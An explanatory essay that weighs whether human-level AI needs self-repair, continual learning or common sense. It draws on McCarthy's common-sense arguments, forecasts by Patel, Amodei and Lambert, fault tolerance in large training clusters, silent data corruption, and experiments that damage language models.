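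Requiring a score of 100% makes every item on the list necessary by definition, including the ability to tell which of two notes is higher. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, yet nobody doubts that she thinks at a human level. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore need a further argument to show that storage matters more than musical pitch. They argue that a system with "amnesia" has to relearn its context in every interaction, which limits its other abilities too. This argument is convincing for long projects but weak for a question that takes five minutes to answer.

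In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, on the definition's website. These models' scores of zero for storage do not show how a newer model with a good external memory would do.

### When nobody can list the relevant facts

The argument about common sense is much older. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy illustrates it with an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these answers, an examiner needs to know about gravity, shadows and janitors, and nobody could have listed all the relevant facts beforehand.

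In what McCarthy calls the "common sense informatic situation", the known facts are incomplete, any fact might turn out to be relevant, and many of the concepts have no exact definition. In a "bounded informatic situation", by contrast, someone has decided in advance what to take into account. An astronomer calculating a comet's path may consider only gravity and ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to build a new theory.

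McCarthy thought all the AI programs of his time worked only in bounded situations. One example was MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that could represent diseases, symptoms and drugs but not doctors or events in time, so a doctor could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

McCarthy's case for necessity is that people redesign a bounded program from outside when it proves too narrow, but nobody redesigns a person. A person must therefore deal with new kinds of facts herself, and a human-level machine would have to do the same. This is a good argument that the ability is necessary by definition, because most human tasks come without a list of relevant facts. The argument does not depend on how the machine works. McCarthy favoured mathematical logic, but he expected most of the same problems to arise with any other approach.

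McCarthy accepted that common sense can be wrong. It relies on what he called nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. People who hear about a bird assume it can fly, and change their minds when they learn it is a penguin. He also gave the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The calculation was correct, but Kelvin had assumed he knew about every source of heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. A machine could make mistakes like Kelvin's and still have human-level common sense.

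Later critics applied the argument to machine learning. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that language, vision and robotics all depend on everyday knowledge. For example, anyone can tell whether it is possible to make a salad out of a polyester shirt, though few people have ever read the answer. They also stressed that each unusual situation is rare but there are very many of them, so a system that has learned only the common cases will keep meeting ones it can't handle. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell warned against treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, and saw common sense as the recurring obstacle.

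Language models have weakened this case. A user can tell a model about the patient who died, or about the janitor, in ordinary words, without an engineer having to redesign the model. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense. But their sample questions are easy, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. They test whether a system has everyday knowledge, while McCarthy was asking whether it could work out for itself which knowledge a problem required.

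Other results from 2025 were less favourable. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to improve this. The models of 2025 thus had a good deal of common sense about situations described in words but much less about scenes shown in videos.

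### Forecasts and disputes since 2025

Patel's forecast for continual learning changed little during 2025. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026 and thought it would be real but partial progress, much as GPT-3 was for in-context learning.

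In the same essay, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces in part, Patel criticised companies for training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which makes the training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not close. He is right that people do not rehearse every program they might one day use. But his two options leave out a third, in which a company teaches a model so many skills in advance that it rarely needs to learn a new one. Such a model would still struggle with facts that did not exist when it was trained, such as a new client's habits.

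Others expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Khoja and Hiscott thought that, among the ten abilities, only the gap in long-term storage needed a breakthrough, and expected one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A system without long-term storage can score at most 90%, so such a model would need at least some. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI cofounder, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, and called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

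The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, and accused Marcus of replacing the definition he had helped write with a harder list of ten requirements. But Forrester's first stage of AGI needs close supervision and works within a specific domain, which is well short of matching people across the range of mental tasks.

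Forrester's account of how Astra learns is more useful. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, earlier models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that helped it manage its memory. It also wrote its own code libraries while playing. These results are strong evidence that a model can now learn a new task within a session, and that the software around it affects how well it learns. But Forrester says the learning "dies with the run", so Astra still had the weakness Patel had complained about fifteen months earlier.

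## The view that none of the three has to be built in

Some AI researchers expect machines to reach human-level cognition without anyone designing self-repair, lifelong learning or common sense into them. They think technicians can keep repairing the hardware, common sense comes from ordinary training, and notes and long context windows can do most of what lifelong learning does for people. They disagree about how much of the learning problem remains unsolved, but they agree that a machine does not have to solve it the way a brain does.

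### The argument from flight

The physicist Max Tegmark compares thinking with flying to explain why a machine can do without self-repair. In Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (2022), he asks whether his interviewer last crossed the Atlantic in a mechanical bird. He says people took 100 years longer to work out how birds fly than to build a different kind of machine that flew faster.

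His explanation is that birds evolved under constraints that have nothing to do with flying. A bird has to assemble and repair itself using only the few elements abundant in nature, such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. It also has to get by on little energy, because many animals starve. Aircraft makers face none of these limits, so they could use a simpler design.

Brains evolved under the same conditions, so Tegmark is "quite confident" that there are much easier ways to build human-level intelligence than the one in our heads. He expects people to understand the brain properly only after they have built AGI and can ask it for help. His view is compatible with Chirimuuta's doubts about running the brain's own processes on silicon, since on his view AGI need not copy those processes, just as an aeroplane does not copy a bird's muscles.

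Mind Matters' *Physicist Max Tegmark Worries About Intelligent AI’s “Suffering”* quotes a shorter version of the argument from December 2022 and rejects it on the grounds that computers follow algorithms and creativity does not. But the article gives no argument for its claim about creativity.

Aeroplanes show that a trait shared by every natural flyer can be unnecessary for flight. Every bird, bat and insect assembles itself, but airliners fly without doing so. Airliners still need upkeep, but mechanics provide it, so self-repair would matter only for an aircraft that nobody could reach.

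However, the comparison cannot show that thinking resembles flying in this respect. Anyone could see that aeroplanes flew, but when Tegmark gave the interview, no machine matched people across the range of mental tasks, so he could only infer that an easier design probably existed.

Continual learning also fits the comparison badly. Feathers are one way of producing flight, and engineers found another. But getting better at a job over several months, as the new employee does, is part of the ability engineers are trying to produce. Under the comparison, engineers can still choose how the machine learns, but they have no reason to leave learning out.

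### Inspiration without copying

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave related advice at a 2017 public panel that included Tegmark. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, quotes LeCun as saying that engineers can take inspiration from biology, "but you don't want to just copy it". He argued that retracing evolution would be a very difficult engineering task.

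The article also says, in Robitzski's words rather than LeCun's, that a machine will not need the brain's mechanisms for self-assembly and self-repair, because people handle the assembly. Robitzski's example of copying too closely is Clément Ader, a nineteenth-century engineer who modelled his flying machines on bats. Robitzski says the machines flew several hundred metres but were largely uncontrollable.

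Neural networks have mostly developed the way LeCun recommended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes how studies of the visual system in cats led to networks that detect edges, then shapes, then whole objects. But backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, did not come directly from neuroscience. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told the magazine that AI researchers were "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

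Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, thinks artificial networks leave out too much biological detail. He told Quanta Magazine that they have no way to reason as a brain does, and that adding such detail would help. For example, he wants to add the information that neuromodulators carry, which his team thinks would help networks learn continuously. But he says engineers can translate the brain's molecules into algorithms without reproducing the chemistry. He and Tegmark disagree about how many ideas to borrow from the brain, but neither requires a machine to be made of living tissue.

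Someone can reject the biological view without accepting current methods. At the 2017 discussion, LeCun also said that "we train neural nets in really stupid ways", quite unlike the way people and animals learn. By about two months, babies understand that an object still exists when they cannot see it, without needing thousands of labelled examples. Robitzski reports that LeCun said "We have no idea" when the panel discussed giving machines this kind of learning.

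### Common sense as a by-product of training

Tegmark illustrates how common sense can arise with a question to a language model. The user says she is going to the mountain with the faces on it, and asks for the capital of the state east of the one the mountain is in. The model has to work out that she means Mount Rushmore, that it is in South Dakota, and that Minnesota lies to the east. It correctly answers Saint Paul.

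In 2022 Tegmark said that many AI researchers would have called this impossible seven years earlier without breakthroughs in logic-based systems and in how a program represents knowledge. McCarthy had spent much of his career looking for such breakthroughs. Instead, the ability appeared when developers gave a fairly simple network more data and computing power.

One correct answer is weak evidence that the ability is reliable. It also doesn't settle whether common sense is necessary, since the model may have used it to answer. But the example counts against the idea that engineers must write everyday knowledge into a machine by hand. A feature can be necessary for human-level cognition even if nobody has to build it separately.

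### Lambert's reply to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, extended the comparison with flight to continual learning. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* replied to Patel's complaint that a deployed model does not improve at a job as an employee would. Lambert said the industry was trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737 as quickly as possible and was "no longer trying to build the bird". In his view, language models reason and systems built on them will learn continually, though in both cases differently from humans.

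Lambert argued that models already pick up context very quickly. He found ChatGPT's memory feature far more useful than it had been, and he expected much more powerful models within 18 months to make it "appear magical". He also repeated a question the AI researcher François Chollet had asked Patel about how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task.

One difference between adaptation and continual learning is how long the result lasts. A receptionist who masters the switchboard in an hour has adapted to a new task, but if she has to master it again every morning, her employer will say that she isn't learning the job. Similarly, a model can be very good at adapting to a task and still have to start over the next time.

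Lambert also questioned the goal. He thinks that AGI does not require drop-in replacements for human workers, that existing systems count as AGI, and that people may want AI to assist workers. This may be a good reason for a company to work on something else, but whether anyone wants a machine that improves like an employee does not affect whether a machine without that ability matches people.

He predicted that developers only need to keep training their systems with more data and computing power to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". In August 2026 it was still easy to tell the difference. Pathways AI, a publication on the economics of AI, reported that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) struggled to learn users' preferences over time. The agents' continual learning consisted of large collections of text files that software inserted into the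 context window. For example, Claude, Anthropic's model, would answer a question about fruit flies and then explain how the answer was relevant to the user's job search.

### Amodei's case for substitutes

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues instead that models could achieve a great deal without continual learning. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he imagined a Nobel prize winner in biology who could no longer absorb new information. She would find research difficult, he said, but ten million people like her would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

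This is plausible, but it concerns the effects of AI rather than human-level cognition. Each of the ten million would be much worse at learning than an ordinary student, and adding more would not change that. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who similarly argues that models without continual learning could still have a "transformational impact".

In the same interview, Amodei explained why he thought continual learning might be easier than it seemed. He compared it with reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier. Developers found, he said, that they could train models to reason by letting them write down their working and rewarding correct answers. He expected scale and "a slightly different way of thinking" to solve continual learning too. The example of reasoning shows that experts can mistake an engineering problem for a fundamental one, but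 it does not show that they have made this mistake about continual learning.

Amodei gave a fuller account in early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. He placed a model's training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A network needs far more data than a person because it starts with random weights, whereas a person is born with a brain that evolution has already organised. He placed in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He thought that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", although he was not sure and expected some gaps.

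His best example is software, where a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said engineers rarely complained that a model had not been at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a worker needs to know.

Patel's video editors are a harder test, since they learn over many months what he and his audience like. Amodei expected a future model to study the old interviews, past edits and online reactions, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. That would cover some of what an editor's learned likes and dislikes contribute, and it is about as close as Amodei comes in the interview to the claim about emotional reactions. The plan works only if the relevant knowledge has left traces that a model can find, and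 what an editor learns from watching Patel wince at a joke may not be in any file.

Later in 2026 Patel himself set out the optimists' case, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A model in training learns about a millionth as much from each example as a person does, but developers train it once and can then use it in billions of sessions. On this argument, Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly matters only if they also learn poorly within a session, and their learning within sessions has been improving. If six months of work could fit into a context window, nobody would need to change the weights. *When Memories Get Good* says with fair confidence that context and memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes, but describes its proposed training method as an untested sketch.

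### How the predictions have turned out

The easiest prediction to check is from Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas, who said that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late November, his prediction looked unlikely to come true.

In August, Patel published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which treats that era as still to come. He expects a model that learns from its work to change every day, which would make a single safety check before release much less useful. He also expects customers to find it hard to switch suppliers, because leaving would be like firing an employee with months of experience. None of this was yet true of the models on sale.

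The closest thing to a counterexample came in November. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded answers on practice maths problems. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to choose its own edits, which it could test by running itself up to 20 times.

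The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The experiment shows a model changing its own weights to some benefit, but human-level work would also require it to keep its improvements from one session to the next.

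A company could still have a better unreleased system, and "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could claim success if users become happy with stored notes. Amodei was more cautious, and in early 2026 saw a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two. He also gave about even odds that a model would match Patel's human editor within one to three years, so that forecast remains open.

### What frozen models have achieved

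Models have meanwhile become much more capable, although they don't learn by updating their weights after release and they rely on people to maintain their hardware. The research group METR measures this progress with a "time horizon". It gives models software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and finds the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

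Progress also surprised people trying to predict it. In mid-January, a forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions for the year, and by early March the one for the time horizon already looked too low. The forecaster had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later decided that this had failed too, when AI systems were proving dozens of obscure theorems. On closer inspection, that result was more ambiguous.

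These results are good evidence that long, difficult tasks don't in practice require self-repair or weight changes after release. But a model completes tasks at its time horizon only half the time. And a model that finishes one 16-hour task may be no better prepared for the next, whereas a person who spent two working days on the first would usually have learned something.

The share of code that models write is weaker evidence. Amodei had predicted that models would soon write 90% of it, and in early 2026 he said that this had happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers, but he called it "a very weak criterion". A model that writes 90% of the lines may do much less than 90% of a programmer's work, which also includes setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. Even a model that did all of today's tasks might leave programmers with new ones. Patel pointed out that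 compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have long written all the lines that computers run.

Amodei estimated that coding models sped up work by about 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel was sceptical because of a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on software they already knew. They felt more productive with AI, but by his account they got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. The developers in the study had also been confident, so his reply would be more convincing if he had measurements to support it. But models have improved since the study, so it cannot show how much they help now.

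### From tasks to whole jobs

Progress has been uneven, which matters for the claim that more training will be enough. Pathways AI described the models of August 2026 as "extraordinarily jagged" and said their judgement was worse than an intern's in many parts of software engineering. Despite his optimism, Amodei told Patel in early 2026, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

Computer use is a good example. Amodei said that scores on the OSWorld test had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year, but that models were not yet reliable enough for many jobs. Patel found even this progress oddly slow, because it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return.

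His explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, using copies of the situation that reset exactly. A thousand agents can each practise adding a missing feature to an identical copy of a program, but they cannot all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and office software, but each takes a lot of work.

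If Patel is right, developers will have the most trouble with work they cannot rehearse, such as dealing with a new client whose habits no simulation could include.

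## Whether cognition depends on hardware that repairs itself

Frozen models also rely on people to maintain their hardware. In a large data centre, a chip, cable or memory module fails every few hours or even minutes. Software moves the work elsewhere, and a technician later deals with the broken part. Nobody can replace a brain's parts, yet most brains work for seventy or eighty years. Much of that durability comes from things other than self-repair, although the idea that thinking requires self-repair is based on this contrast between brains and machines.

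### Four ways to survive broken parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked how people can go on thinking after injuries that kill great numbers of brain cells. In *Robustness and Recovery*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he considered four explanations:

- **Duplication:** the system has several copies of each function in different places, and another copy takes over when one fails.
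- **Self-repair:** the system replaces the parts it has lost.
- **Distributed processes:** each function is spread over many places, so a small injury slightly weakens many functions and destroys none.
- **Accumulation:** the system has learned several ways to reach the same goal, so it can lose one and use another.

Minsky was sure that the brain used all these methods, but he thought healing could not explain much of its robustness, because brain cells do not usually regenerate as the cells of many other organs do. He presumed that this ability had not evolved because it would not have helped. The connections between brain cells store what a person has learned, so new cells would be useless unless the same process also restored those connections. If a stroke destroyed the cells that let a pianist play a sonata from memory, new cells without the old connections would not restore that ability.

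Minsky illustrates duplication with a machine that has ten copies of every function. If an accident destroys half the machine's parts at random, a function disappears only if it loses all ten copies, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. This protects any one function well, but a machine with a thousand functions would still have about a 62% chance of losing at least one. The copies must also be far apart, since a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue and could destroy all ten at once.

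Without repair, the protection weakens with each accident. The chance that a given function has disappeared rises to about 1 in 18 after a second accident of the same size and about 1 in 4 after a third. If the machine replaced its lost copies between accidents, the risk from each accident would stay at 1 in 1,024. Whether a machine needs repair therefore depends on how long it has to last.

### Correcting errors without mending parts

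John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how a machine could give reliable answers even though its parts make mistakes. His basic method is to give the same problem to three identical units and accept the answer that at least two agree on.

Suppose each unit has a probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The vote goes wrong if exactly two units are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Adding these gives:

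chance of a wrong vote = 3p² − 2p³

If each unit is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

However, the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it also makes a mistake 1% of the time, the final error rate is about 1.03%, slightly worse than using a single unit. Von Neumann showed that if the vote-counting parts fail at least one time in six, voting can't control errors over a long calculation, and they build up until the result is no better than a coin toss. Tripling the parts at every stage would also multiply their number by about 59,000 over ten stages, and he called this method impractical.

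His alternative was to send each message along a large bundle of lines and take the value carried by most of them. At intervals, a "restoring organ" takes majority votes among randomly chosen groups of three lines. If 20% of the lines are wrong and the voting parts work, one round of voting reduces the error to about 10%, and a second to about 3%. This almost restores the original message but doesn't repair any broken components.

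A long calculation on unreliable parts needs error correction because, as Gács (1986) points out, information stored during the calculation decays and "must be actively maintained". In practice, any lasting thinker therefore needs to maintain its information. A machine can do this with spare parts and regular checks, without having to repair its broken components.

Von Neumann's scheme may not explain how brains stay reliable. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Engineers found the scheme more useful. In 1962 R. E. Lyons analysed computers with triple-modular redundancy, in which three units vote and each unit could be anything from a single adder to a complete computer.

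### Maintenance and recovery in the brain

The brain repairs itself at a small scale. Its cells constantly break down and rebuild their proteins, most of which last only days or weeks. This maintenance can't stop for long, and neurons begin to die within minutes of losing oxygen.

Whole neurons in the neocortex, however, are about as old as the person, as Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues (2006) found in *Neocortical neurogenesis in humans is restricted to development*. They dated the neurons using the nuclear weapons tests of the 1950s and 1960s, which briefly raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air. A cell's DNA keeps the carbon it had when the cell formed, so its carbon-14 shows roughly how old the cell is.

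The hippocampus, which helps form memories, may be an exception. Using the same method, Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013) estimated that about 700 new neurons join each adult hippocampus every day. Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues (2018) looked for young neurons directly and detected none in adults. Even 700 a day would be far too few to rebuild an area destroyed by a stroke.

People nevertheless recover a good deal of language after a stroke. Pedersen, Jørgensen and colleagues (1995), in *Aphasia in acute stroke*, followed 881 stroke patients in Copenhagen, of whom 38% had aphasia on admission and 18% at discharge. Most of the improvement came early, and 95% of patients whose aphasia was severe at first reached their final level of language within ten weeks. Some of this recovery probably happened because swelling went down and blood returned to cells that had stopped working but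 had not died. Where cells had died, other parts of the brain had to take over.

Young brains can reorganise much more. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a large stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth. They had good language abilities, and their brains processed language in the right hemisphere, in areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. Because the stroke happened before they had learned to speak, they were developing language there for the first time, not recovering it.

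Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. Granovetter, Robert and colleagues (2022) tested people who had this operation in childhood. Adults normally rely mainly on the left hemisphere to recognise words and on the right to recognise faces. The patients averaged over 80% on both kinds of task whichever hemisphere remained, though they did worse than people with both hemispheres.

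In all these cases, surviving tissue takes over a function and the lost tissue does not grow back. Human thought therefore doesn't depend on replacing dead neurons, even when many have died. These cases can't show whether it depends on the maintenance inside each cell, because nobody survives without that maintenance.

### How data centres work around failures

Minsky's explanation of why the brain does not replace its cells does not apply to most computers. A new brain cell lacks the connections of the old one, but a technician can install a blank chip and copy the lost data onto it from storage, and the new chip will then do exactly what the old one did.

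Engineers rely on this when they train a large model. Thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, share the work and combine their results at every step. One failed chip can therefore stop all the others. The usual remedy is called checkpoint and restart:

1. At regular intervals, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume training.
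2. When something fails, software stops the job and looks for the faulty machine.
3. A spare machine takes its place.
4. All the machines load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. The team had hardware problems almost every week, and each time they swapped out the failed server and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

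*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a much bigger run, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours across the cluster. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the exact number of GPUs as 16,384 in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. At that size, the rate is one interruption per GPU in nearly six years. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the interruptions, and software bugs caused most of the rest. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated systems handled the other interruptions.

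The brain cannot shut down for repairs, and very large computing clusters have started to avoid it too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this. With 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and a full restart took up to 10, which left as little as 8 minutes for training. The team therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each working on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue. The restarted group copies the current weights from the others and contributes nothing to its first shared update, so it does not disturb their work.

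When chips fail, the Google system described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) removes the affected section and continues training on the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Each failure delays training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for new machines used to take ten minutes or more.

| Training run | Size | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs | about one every 3 hours | over 90% |
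| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs | not given for this run | up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | several groups of 8,960 chips | several an hour | 93.4% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, earlier run | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, full restarts | about 100,000 GPUs | one every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, separate groups | about 100,000 GPUs | one every 18 minutes | 80% |

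The companies measure training time in slightly different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little. But the fall to 44% shows that failures could have limited how large a cluster was worth building. Meta recovered most of the lost time by reorganising the work, using chips that were no better at repairing themselves.

Google's chips also show that a machine can work around faults without repairing them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 9,216 chips in blocks of 64. Tiny movable mirrors redirect the light that carries data between blocks, so the machine can replace a failed block with any other block in seconds or less. When it runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, it has 16 spare blocks. The machine can find a fault and route around it by itself, but Google has to remove the faulty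 units from service and repair them later.

### Errors that set off no alarm

A chip that keeps running but produces wrong results is more dangerous than one that stops working, which is fairly easy to deal with. Engineers call these errors silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that they can get past the error-correcting codes that protect computer data and may go unnoticed for a long time.

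Such errors can also spread during training. Wan and colleagues explain that the machines pool their results, so a wrong number from one machine can affect the update that all of them apply to the weights. Pooling also hides the error's source, and in one case the team needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines.

Silent corruption is the strongest reason to think that the condition of the hardware affects a machine's thinking as well as its running time. A model trained on a faulty chip might learn something wrong and keep it. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and that the largest immediate error isn't necessarily the most harmful. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, and describes their cumulative effect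 on the finished model as largely unexplored.

Google expected these errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023). Meta recorded six in 54 days of its Llama 3 training run, or one every nine days.

Repeating a training step should give the same result, so engineers treat a mismatch as a sign of a faulty chip. When a step in the Gemini 2.5 run looked suspicious, software immediately repeated it and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps and found real hardware errors in 6% of those, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The software usually identified a faulty chip within minutes, whereas this could take many hours in earlier runs. Google's newest chips also repeat a random sample of their own calculations when part of the circuit would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this has caught defective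 units that every other test had missed.

Catching such errors still takes skilled people. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which staff traced to seven machines after investigations lasting several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. A system that had to do without people would need to find the broken part itself, which is as difficult as replacing it.

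### Damage to a trained network

Researchers have also deliberately damaged models by changing their weights or switching off parts of the network while the chips work normally. These experiments show how much redundancy a model acquires in training without anyone designing it in.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers, which combine information from different words. A later layer often compensated by contributing more to the correct answer. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They were surprised to find it even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with damage.

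Language models compensate only partly for a damaged layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this compensation in models of various types and sizes, though it varied a lot from one text to another. The paper traces some of it to a routine step near the end of the calculation that rescales the network's signals. When one signal disappears, this step makes the remaining ones larger. The compensation happens at once and changes no weights, so the damaged layer stays damaged and the "self-repair" is a form of redundancy.

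Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that some openly available models could lose up to about half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. A small amount of further training helped the shortened models recover. Such tests may miss some of what the models lost, but the results are consistent with many layers doing overlapping work.

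In other places, models are extremely fragile. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight to zero in a model with 7 billion weights left the model unable to write sensible text and no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered the model's scores by only a few percentage points.

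Brains also tolerate a lot of damage except in a few vital places. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, but a small stroke in the brainstem may leave them in a coma. Damage to a model is easier to undo, because anyone with a copy can restore the missing weight in an instant, while nobody can restore the lost brainstem cells.

### Chips, circuits and robots that adapt to damage

Engineers have built several systems that they call self-healing or self-repairing. Most of them restore a function by using the parts that still work.

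Scientific American's *How Self-Healing Microchips Recover* describes a chip that a team at the California Institute of Technology made in 2013. The researchers used a laser to burn away large areas of its more than 100,000 transistors. A processor on the chip then found which pathways had failed and adjusted the rest, so the chip kept functioning as long as the laser had missed its data stores. Ali Hajimiri, a Caltech engineer, said such chips could "diagnose and fix their own problems" without human help. But burnt sections stay burnt, so each chip has a limited life, according to the article.

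Liu, Harkin and colleagues (2018) based *SPANNER*, a circuit for spiking neural networks, on a mechanism in the brain. The artificial neurons in these networks communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. When some of a real neuron's connections fail and it falls silent, an astrocyte may send a signal that makes the remaining connections more likely to transmit. The circuit imitates this signal, so its healthy connections compensate for the faulty ones without repairing them. It maintained its performance with up to 40% of its connections faulty. With 80% faulty, performance fell by about 20%.

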